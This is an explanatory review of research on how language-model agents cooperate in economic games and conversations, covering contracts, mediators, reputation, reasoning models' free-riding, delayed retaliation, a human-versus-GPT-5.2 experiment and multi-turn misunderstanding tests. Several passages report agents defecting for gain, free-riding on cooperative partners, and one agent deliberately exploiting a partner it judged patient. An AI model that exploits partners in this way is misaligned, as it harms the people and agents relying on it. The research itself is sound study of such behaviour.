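If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 and B gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the two transfers cancel out. A now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperating is the dominant action. Any transfer above 1 point would have this effect. Two selfish players also do better by signing, since they get 2 points each with the contract and 1 each without it. An agent risks nothing by signing, because the contract is void if the other refuses.

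The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each makes a proposal by filling in a short form, for example with the payment to attach to each action. The agents read one another's proposals in plain sentences and vote for every one they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. The agents can't argue for their proposals or haggle over the terms, so the conversation is very limited. But unlike a promise, an agreement reached this way changes the payoffs.

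### What the mechanisms achieved

The first column of figures gives the average attainable share when every model played with every other. The second shows what happens when better-scoring models spread through the population.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, full history | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | – |
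| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under every mechanism in the table, selfish players can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. In games that depend on repeated play, this requires further rounds to be likely enough. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium, so the differences in the table show how well these models used each mechanism. The ranking of mechanisms might be different with other models.

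Repetition worked much better in some games than in others. The average payoffs imply a share of about 89% in the trust game and 77% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 36% in the Traveller's Dilemma and 33% in the public goods game. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected unprovoked in the first round of the last two games.

Reputation led to less cooperation than repeated play did, and giving agents more information seems to have reduced cooperation further. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. Shorter histories tended to produce more cooperation, perhaps because models handle long records badly.

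Contracts had the highest average, but they didn't benefit everyone equally. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. A contract can transfer points from one signer to another, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Claude's results varied widely, though, and each combination of models played only three times.

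The program running the game also enforced the contracts perfectly, because it moved the points itself. Two agents working for different companies would need somebody to collect the money. However, the agents needed little skill at designing contracts. In most games, at least one proposal won everybody's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and one good proposal was usually enough.

To calculate the last column, Tewolde and colleagues imagined a population that starts with equal numbers of each model. At each of 1,000 steps, models that score above average become more common and the rest become rarer, as might happen if users kept switching to the agents that earned them the most. The models' behaviour stays fixed, and the calculation reuses the results of games already played. With a mechanism in place, this process mostly removes weak players such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to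 a good mediator. Without a mechanism, the process removes the cooperators, and the share falls from 7% to 2%.

### Selfish or obedient?

The near-universal defection in CoopEval may only show that the models followed instructions. CoopEval told every agent that its objective was to maximise its own points, and an agent with that objective should defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou gave their agents the same goal.

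Given this objection, the 7% is weak evidence of how the models would treat a partner if nobody had told them what to aim for. The objection matters less for the mechanism results, because Tewolde and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would cooperate even on behalf of entirely selfish users. The agents cooperated while still following the selfish instruction, and the reasons they wrote down were most often about their own payoffs and the best replies to other players.

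Obedience can't explain defection in experiments that give the models no goal. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told models the rules of several games, said that everything else was uncertain, and asked them to choose. They compared models from four companies with versions built to reason at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

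| Without reasoning | | With reasoning | |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 |

OpenAI's o1 and Google's Thinking model usually defected, even without instructions to maximise anything. But three of the four non-reasoning models almost always cooperated, so not all language models defect by default.

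GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of these games but only about half the time in CoopEval. The selfish goal may explain the difference, but CoopEval also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, which can reduce cooperation by itself. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o's cooperation rate in a one-shot public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it wrote out its reasoning in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

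This is better evidence about reasoning than the table is, because the model stayed the same. One trial also bears on the question of obedience. The model's last reasoning step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the instructions had not mentioned self-interest. The model may have treated the question as a textbook problem with a selfish right answer, and so adopted the goal that the researchers gave CoopEval's agents.

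### Reasoning and free-riding

Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but each additional o1 agent reduced the group's earnings. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%.

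Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a game where agents could enforce cooperation. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds without exchanging messages. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of one group could then pay to reward or punish each other. Here too, the instructions set no goal.

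Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as the 18.3 that people contributed in the 2006 experiment on which the researchers based the game. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and DeepSeek-V3 14.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4, and it gave 5 or fewer in 69% of cases. To enforce cooperation, every model used rewards more often than punishments, whereas people did the opposite.

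The evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is weaker here than the title suggests. o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 and then 12.6 at the highest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning caused free-riding, although the highest level was run only once and the agents' payoffs fell as effort rose. Models with and without reasoning also differ in many other aspects of their training.

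Models can also defect without explicit reasoning. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off defected like the others, as did Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models partly on text from reasoning models, but did not test this.

Earlier research found that language models were more cooperative than people. In *Nicer Than Humans*, for example, Fontana and colleagues found that earlier models were unusually forgiving and slow to retaliate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama's contributions and GPT-4o's 95% are consistent with this. These findings don't contradict CoopEval, since the models were older, many of the games were different, and the instructions often set no selfish goal.

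A model's behaviour in one game also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of Li and Shirado's 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet it always gave more than 5 tokens in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran. Giving a model a group goal doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the experiment on free help, o3 shared badly even though its instructions were to maximise the group's revenue.

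### Negotiating with strangers

Unlike these games, the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, let agents talk at length about what each of them wanted. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe how agents from 25 teams did with partners they had not met before. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters. The teams competed by writing the code around the model, which handled things like an agent's memory and the questions it asked itself before acting.

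There were five kinds of scenario. Friends who like different pubs try to spend the evening together, but some pubs turn out to be closed. Merchants haggle over prices. Workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but anyone who keeps working still gets paid. The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers happy. Contestants on a reality show discuss and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken.

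The teams practised on public scenarios, but the organisers scored them on 14 new ones. Their agents played with characters that the organisers had written and kept secret, and with the best rival agents. In some games, copies of the agent under test formed the majority, which showed whether they could keep cooperating despite a few uncooperative players. In others, the agent was the only newcomer and had to adapt to the other players' habits.

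The organisers rescaled the results so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. That average can't be compared with CoopEval's attainable shares, which are measured from what players get when everyone defects. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each kind of scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were notably poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The strike scenario, for example, calls for both skills, because an agent needs to persuade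 others to join and put pressure on those who keep working.

The labels overlap too much to identify the weak skills with confidence. Four of the five kinds of scenario, all but haggling, carry the persuasion label. Only the strike and the reality show carry the label for discouraging antisocial behaviour. A low score for either skill may therefore reflect something else that made those scenarios difficult.

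The low scores may also reflect the contest's conditions more than the abilities of language models in general. Smith and colleagues note that Gemma sometimes failed to produce relevant text. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to them. The results give a reasonable idea of what a small model from 2024 could do, but they are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

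### When retaliation comes late

Repetition supports cooperation only if a defector expects its partner to respond. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested what happens when that response is delayed. Two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma continuously for 60 seconds without chatting, and could change their move every second. Each change took effect, and became visible to the partner, only after a delay of up to 20 seconds.

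Delay makes defection more tempting. In this game an agent earns 3 points per second while both cooperate and 5 while it exploits a cooperating partner. With a 5-second delay, the partner's retaliation takes at least 5 seconds to take effect, and the defector gains about 10 extra points before then. The agents knew about the delay and aimed only to maximise their own reward.

Pairs of GPT-5-mini and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated most when there was no delay. Mutual cooperation fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower retaliation. They argue that at moderate delays, one defection set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation, while at long delays, replies took so long that such chains seldom started. A simple program produced much the same curve by usually copying its partner's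 last move and otherwise defecting more often as the delay increased.

The recovery may depend on the games being short. With a delay of 20 seconds, a minute has room for only two or three exchanges, and the researchers measured cooperation over the last 20 seconds. In a longer game, agents might have time to retaliate, and the recovery might disappear. The researchers also ran only ten trials for each delay and gave every agent the same agreeable, careless and anxious personality.

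The fall in cooperation at short delays is easier to explain, and one agent's written reasoning shows how it could happen. With a 5-second delay, the agent noticed that its partner had not retaliated against an earlier defection, took this as a sign of patience and goodwill, and chose to defect.

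## How well do people and conversational agents cooperate?

The players in those games were all models. When one side is a person, cooperation also depends on whether the person is willing to cooperate with a machine and whether the agent finds out what the person wants. A 2026 laboratory experiment suggests that people cooperate readily with an AI after talking with it. Agents do their part less well, since they seldom ask what a person means and often make mistakes when the details of a request arrive over several messages.

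### Seven games against GPT-5.2

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money at two British universities. Each person played seven games. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted about five rounds on average. In each round, both players got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. A point was worth 8 pence, and the researchers paid each participant for one game chosen at random.

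The instructions told participants whether their partner was an AI chatbot or another participant. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 and started each game with no memory of the earlier ones. The experiment had four groups:

| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 54 | 85% |
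| Another participant | before every round | 54 | 76% |

As in CoopEval's repeated games, a selfish player does better to cooperate with a partner who would answer one defection by defecting from then on, a strategy called grim trigger. With these payoffs, defecting gains 7 points now but loses an average of 52 later, so cooperating is better by 45. Against a partner who always defects, trying cooperation once costs 17 points. Let *p* be the chance that the partner plays grim trigger rather than always defecting. Cooperating at the start then pays if:

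45p > 17(1 − p)

This holds whenever *p* is above 17/62, or about 27%. A single believable message could easily raise a doubtful player's expectation past that point.

### Why one chat was enough

GPT-5.2 behaved much the same in all three groups that played against it. It cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% of games or more, whether or not it had talked to its partner. But people who could not chat cooperated in the first round of only 50% to 65% of games, compared with 85% to 93% for people who could chat before every round.

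In the chat before a game, GPT-5.2 almost always announced a rule for the whole game, such as cooperating as long as its partner did. It then rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that this is why further chats added nothing, since there was seldom a broken agreement to repair. When cooperation did break down in the group that chatted before every round, the person was the first to defect 95% of the time.

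That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Anwar and Georgalos followed the design of an earlier study by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people cooperated 79% of the time with one chat before each game and 90% with a chat before every round. But those players saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong one time in ten. Further talk may have helped them because it cleared up errors in the signal, not because people are less reliable than GPT-5.2. Testing human pairs with accurate signals and only one chat per game would help separate the two explanations.

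Experience also partly made up for the lack of chat. In the group without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three, presumably because people learned that GPT-5.2 would usually cooperate.

The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played at Lancaster, while the silent group and the human pairs played at Birmingham, which weakens two of the comparisons. Differences between the two sets of students are unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chatting, but they could more easily explain the 9-point gap between 85% cooperation with the AI and 76% with a person.

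### Tit-for-tat for people

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated people's strategies from their moves. Of the people who chatted with another person before every round, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Another 15% cooperated unconditionally. Of those who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally and none played tit-for-tat.

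So people seem to reciprocate with other people and to be more lenient with the AI, though the evidence for the leniency is fairly weak. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation call for the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16% of the rounds in this AI group came after a defection. The fall in tit-for-tat is statistically clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Although unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy, more than half of the people best fitted strategies that respond in some way to their partner's moves, including grim trigger.

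### Whose promises, whose threats?

Anwar and Georgalos had participants chat before every round of a game. Participants who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept the promise in 98% of the cases where the partner had cooperated or the game was just starting. Those who threatened to punish defection carried out the threat in only 50% of the 108 cases where the partner had just defected.

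These figures combine people's messages with GPT-5.2's, but they mainly show how far GPT-5.2 kept its word, because it made nearly all of the threats and conditional promises. Based on the rates for each speaker, GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats in those chats and people made about 14, so at least 94 of the 108 threats that were tested must have been GPT-5.2's. People made only about 10 of the 520 conditional promises.

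The evidence about people is limited. In the chats before every round, people made only 26 statements to GPT-5.2 about a rule they would follow, and they acted on 22 of them. Promises were a modest guide to what players would do in the games between two people, where players cooperated after 85% of the messages that committed them to a choice and after 78% of the others.

GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats were not necessarily bluffs. The count covers threats made in the chat just after a defection, so it would include a message in which GPT-5.2 forgave the first defection and warned against a second. When it could not chat, GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, for an average of 2.4 rounds. Being able to chat seems to have made it retaliate less.

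### The machine penalty

Earlier research suggested that people would treat an AI worse than a person. In a 2024 review, Bonnefon and colleagues called people's lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty". According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary of this research, the penalty is clearest in games played once and without communication. In experiments published in 2021, Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Distrust can't explain that result, because people who expect cooperation and still defect are taking advantage of it.

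Earlier evidence also suggested that talking could close the gap, even without fluent conversation. In 2018, Crandall and colleagues gave machine players a set of pre-programmed messages, which roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation and brought it close to the rate between two people.

The new experiment is consistent with that result, since people who could chat cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as much as with each other. The difference in the AI's favour was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

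However, the experiment can't show that chatting removed a penalty, because no pairs of people played in silence. The nearest comparison is again with Dvorak and Fehrler, whose silent pairs cooperated in 26% of rounds, less often than people did with a silent GPT-5.2. The misleading signals made cooperation riskier for the human pairs, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a penalty that chatting could have removed. Anwar and Georgalos still see a penalty in the silent games, because people often defected against an AI that had opened by cooperating. This shows that people exploited the AI, but not that they would have exploited a human partner less.

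### Outside the laboratory

The experiment used one model with one set of instructions, and that model was a very dependable partner. The results don't show how people would respond to an agent that lied, changed its mind or worked for a company trying to take advantage of them. The players also knew all the payoffs and had only two moves, so there was almost nothing to misunderstand, but in ordinary use the agent often has to find out what the person wants.

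In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied twelve graduate students who used a coaching agent for two weeks. The agent started a conversation each morning to plan the day and another each evening to review it. Across 336 conversations, the students accepted some suggestions, negotiated over others and corrected the agent when it made wrong assumptions, though at times they resisted or lost interest. The researchers traced many of the breakdowns to the agent, which could be rigid, move the conversation on too early and promise too much. The study had too few students to show how common these problems are, and no human coach for comparison.

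### How often do agents ask?

Researchers have directly compared models with people on grounding, the work of checking that both sides have understood. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and requests for charity donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write the next message instead. They then counted three kinds of grounding: questions that clear up a possible misunderstanding, questions that ask for more detail, and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

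GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain grounding acts, which help speakers check that they understand each other, and GPT-4 did little better. Human supporters asked for more detail in 28% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. They sought clarification in 3% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 never did.

Prompting GPT-3.5 to do more grounding raised its rate of requests for detail to 42%, well above the human rate, but it still often asked where the human supporter had not. Questions at those points can also be useful, but an agent that asks constantly is tiresome, so counting questions is a poor way to measure grounding.

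In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared real conversations between people and OpenAI's models with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users had to correct the assistant or restate their request in about 23% of their turns with the models, compared with about 7% with a human assistant.

The paper's best-known finding is that models were a third as likely as people to clarify. The people in that comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of turns, while the models clarified in 2%. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the models did no worse on this measure than people in the same role. The gap in follow-up questions is more convincing, because users asked almost 16 times as many as the models did but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models also supplied more than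 the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

Misunderstandings early in a conversation tended to continue. In one set of conversations, 12% of users' first turns dealt with a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the user's next turn would do the same rose to 30%. This may be partly because the model can't fulfill some requests, however well it and the user understand each other.

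Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a test made from 1,740 real opening requests. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a suitable question in only about 2% of the cases labeled as needing one. They did well only on requests that needed no question. The result probably overstates the problem, because the researchers labeled the requests by predicting how the user would react to the answer. Some requests labeled as needing a question, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", can get a useful answer without one.

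Models may sometimes notice that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most models said yes for roughly 60% to 80% of them. But when the models had to answer the questions, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% figure overstates how well they recognise ambiguity.

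### The wrong quarter

One question can save an agent a lot of work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant financial quarters, not calendar ones. The figures here are invented. A manager asks an agent for second-quarter sales. The company's financial year starts in February, so its second quarter runs from May to July.

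| Month | Sales |
|---|---|
| April | £100,000 |
| May | £120,000 |
| June | £130,000 |
| July | £150,000 |

Suppose a manager asks an agent for second-quarter sales, meaning the financial quarter from May to July. The agent adds up April to June instead and reports £350,000, when the figure the manager wanted is £400,000. The agent's arithmetic is right and its report looks finished, so the manager may not notice the mistake before passing the figure on. The agent can't work out from the sales data which quarter the manager meant, but it could have asked one question before starting: "Do you mean April to June, or your financial second quarter?"

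Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly such an answer loses its value. They removed a necessary detail from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied it after agents had done a set share of the work. When the missing detail was the goal itself, as in the quarterly report, agents that never learned it succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time on one set of tool-using tasks. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this rate to 78%, almost as high as the 80% with full instructions from the start. Learning it 30% of the way through raised the rate only to 50%, and learning it 70% of the way through did not help.

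Answers about which data to use stayed somewhat useful for longer, perhaps because agents could find part of the information themselves. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so the best time to ask about a missing goal was at the first or second step.

In a separate set of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Claude's halfway through, which would usually be too late to correct a wrong goal. However, these sessions used different and often longer tasks, so the best time to ask may have been different.

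*LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for this research, reports that GPT-5.2 also asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too few. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

### Lost over several messages

People often leave details out of a request and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models cope with this. They split each of 600 instructions from standard tests into pieces. The instructions covered programming, database queries, commands for software tools, arithmetic, captions and summaries. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

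In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably give 60 / 20 = 3 hours. But 8 snowballs melt every hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour, and the right answer is 60 / 12 = 5 hours. A model that has already answered 3 hours has to drop that answer and start again. It could have avoided the mistake by asking whether there was anything else it needed to know.

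All 15 models did worse when the instructions came in pieces over several messages, with scores falling by 39% on average. The models included some of the strongest of early 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a single message listed the same pieces, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times in each form, which let them separate two possible causes. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and its unreliability as the difference between its best and worst runs:

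unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

If a model scores 90 in a good run and 40 in a bad one, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 50. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by only 16% on average, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but their success varied greatly between runs.

The researchers blame early guesses, long replies that add further assumptions, and a tendency to build on earlier wrong answers. One of their follow-up tests supports the last explanation. After giving the details in pieces over a conversation, the user repeated them all in a final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the same details in one message with no earlier conversation. The remaining 14-point gap must come from what was already in the conversation.

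A person whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one and put everything in the first message. Many already start over. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, about 11% of returning users' sessions repeated or corrected a request from the previous half hour.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the underlying problem is miscommunication between user and model about what the user wants, not a lack of ability. They reduced the loss in performance by reconstructing the user's full instruction from the conversation. The high scores when models get all the pieces in one message fit this view. But working out what a person wants from a conversation is itself an ability, and agents need it in ordinary use.

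The simulated user makes the size of the loss harder to interpret. It supplied details one at a time even if the model asked for all of them, and nobody told the models that more details were coming. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse, because real users may never supply everything. But a real user can also object to a wrong answer, while the simulated user was only meant to supply the next detail.

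### Newer models

By September 2026, newer models had nearly closed the gap on programming but not on the other tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of Laban and Hayashi's tasks and added a version in which the user suggests a change and then decides against it. For example, a user buying four bags wonders about buying two, then sticks with four. The total should stay at $300, but a model that acts on the rejected idea will calculate $150.

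| Model | Task | One message | Several messages | Several messages, with a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Programming | 96% | 93% | 85% |
| | Arithmetic | 95% | 77% | 62% |
| | Database queries | 94% | 43% | 36% |
| | Tool commands | 87% | 41% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Programming | 97% | 88% | 81% |
| | Arithmetic | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| | Database queries | 94% | 42% | 35% |
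| | Tool commands | 95% | 51% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Programming | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| | Arithmetic | 98% | 56% | 54% |
| | Database queries | 93% | 36% | 36% |
| | Tool commands | 94% | 38% | 34% |

On the 2025 programming tasks, GPT-4.1's score had fallen from 97% to 73%. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on conversational programming may explain the improvement. The progress is fragile even in programming. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 88% to 58% when the user only asked two questions about a requirement, without changing anything.

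The database scores should be treated with more caution. Five of the eight models in the main comparison, ranging from a mid-sized open model to Claude Sonnet 5, scored 42% or 43% over several messages. Models of such different ability are unlikely to be equally bad at following a conversation, so the way the test presents or marks these tasks may be limiting the scores. Chen and colleagues also marked only the final reply, while Laban and Hayashi stopped as soon as a model gave a correct answer, so comparisons between the two years are rough.

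Rejected changes lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's arithmetic score by another 15 points but did not lower Claude Sonnet 5's. Across ten models, some of them small and old, about 60% of the new mistakes after a rejected change contained the rejected detail. The models seem to have assumed that the user wanted the details they mentioned.

Other 2026 tests also find that models do worse later in a conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 for a patient's opening question to 59 for the next one, though this may be because later questions are harder. *TurnWise* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing models' answers in conversation with their own single-turn answers, and GPT-5 Chat still did worse over several turns.

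*ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of agents that use software tools, found smaller losses. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, with most of the drop at the first follow-up. Some of that drop may come from the model judge, which couldn't see earlier tool results and so might not have recognised where a reused fact came from. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but it had less room to fall because it started at 57.6%.

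Models also fail in different ways. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models keep track of long conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an old price after a user had revised it several times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. Grok 4.5 was among the best at working out what users were referring to, but it didn't always act on what it recalled. It recalled that a user had a cat and identified lilies as poisonous to cats, then recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them.

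## Can an agent learn lasting cooperation by watching people?

Most of the tests described so far covered a single conversation or game. When an assistant works with the same people for months, its mistakes also change how they treat it. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) illustrates this with an invented team lead, Alice, who teaches her AI assistant to write to colleagues with empathy and to give constructive feedback rather than blunt orders. Under pressure, it still sends terse updates. It also divides work unfairly among colleagues who have told it about their personal constraints. The team stops mentioning these constraints, the assistant never asks about them, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

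Suppose the developers had trained the assistant to imitate recorded conversations between colleagues. After several weeks, its history with Alice would be long and unlike anything in the recordings. The team's silence is also a reaction to the assistant's mistakes, so the recordings might contain no example of how to respond to that silence.

Çelikok and colleagues assume that individuals adapt to whoever they work with, and that a population such as software engineers has conventions that let its members cooperate with new teammates. They prove that, under these assumptions, an agent can learn to cooperate from much less data than it would need to imitate people for the whole interaction. But the proof covers small games rather than conversations, and the amount of data is manageable only if people settle on a way to cooperate within a few moves.

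### A game with private preferences

In the model, two players repeat a game for a fixed number of stages, T. At each stage, both choose from the same N actions. Each player has a type, θ, which represents its preferences about how to do the work. A player of type θ gets G(a, b; θ) points, from 0 to 1, for choosing action a when its partner chooses b. Players know their own type but not their partner's.

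The first assumption, consistency, is about regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by picking the best single action and sticking to it, given what its partner did:

regret = max over a of Σ G(a, bₛ; θ) − Σ G(aₛ, bₛ; θ)

Here aₛ and bₛ are the two players' actions at stage s, and the sums run over all T stages. Suppose two colleagues choose between methods A and B ten times and get 1 point each whenever they match. One chooses A six times and B four times, and the other matches five times. Always choosing A would have earned the second colleague 6 points instead of 5, so the regret is 1, or 0.1 per stage. A player is consistent if, for every type it might have and against any partner at all:

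regret / T ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

Both ε and δ are small numbers. A consistent player may take time to adapt, but nobody can exploit it for long.

The second assumption, compatibility, is about pairs. Two players are compatible if they do about as well together as at a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, which here means an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players. Let u₁ and u₂ be their average points per stage, and v₁ and v₂ what they would get at one such equilibrium. Then, for every combination of types:

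v₁ − u₁ ≤ ε and v₂ − u₂ ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

A set of players is a socially intelligent class if every member is consistent and every two members are compatible. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows how such a class could work. Its members use their first few moves as a handshake to reveal their types, then play an equilibrium agreed in advance for those types. If the partner gets the handshake wrong or regret grows too large, a member switches to a cautious learning rule that keeps its regret low against any partner.

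The agent's aim is to serve the partner. Let w be the partner's points per stage at whichever Pareto-optimal equilibrium is worst for the partner, and let θ₂ be the partner's type. Then:

altruistic regret = T × w − Σ G(bₛ, aₛ; θ₂)

Altruistic regret is a weaker standard than its name suggests, because it compares the partner's outcome with the partner's worst acceptable outcome. For example, suppose that in the couple choosing between the opera and a prize fight, the opera lover values an evening at the opera at 1 and an evening at the fight at 0.5. An agent that takes the opera lover to the fight every time still has zero altruistic regret.

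### Why one assumption isn't enough

Consistent players can get stuck in a worse outcome. Suppose matching on A earns each player 1 point, matching on B earns 0.5, and a mismatch earns nothing. Two players who always choose B have no regret, since either would have earned nothing by switching to A alone. Recordings of people stuck like this contain no examples of a better outcome. An agent that knew the payoffs could keep choosing A until its partner followed, but it doesn't know its partner's type, and players who are merely consistent have no reason to reveal theirs.

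Compatible players who aren't consistent cooperate perfectly with anyone who completes their handshake, but they may punish a single wrong move for the rest of the game. An outsider then has to imitate a member without any mistakes. If each player has two actions and the handshake takes ten stages, there are 2²⁰ possible handshakes, or about a million. An agent that meets a handshake it has never seen can only guess its own ten moves, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If its recordings cover half of the possible handshakes and all are equally likely, it fails about half the time.

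### Imitate, then commit

With both assumptions in place, the agent doesn't have to imitate people for the whole game. Çelikok and colleagues propose a strategy with a short opening of t stages:

1. From the recordings, the agent works out how often people of its own type chose each action after each possible history.
2. For the first t stages, it chooses actions at those rates. After a history that it has never seen, it chooses at random.
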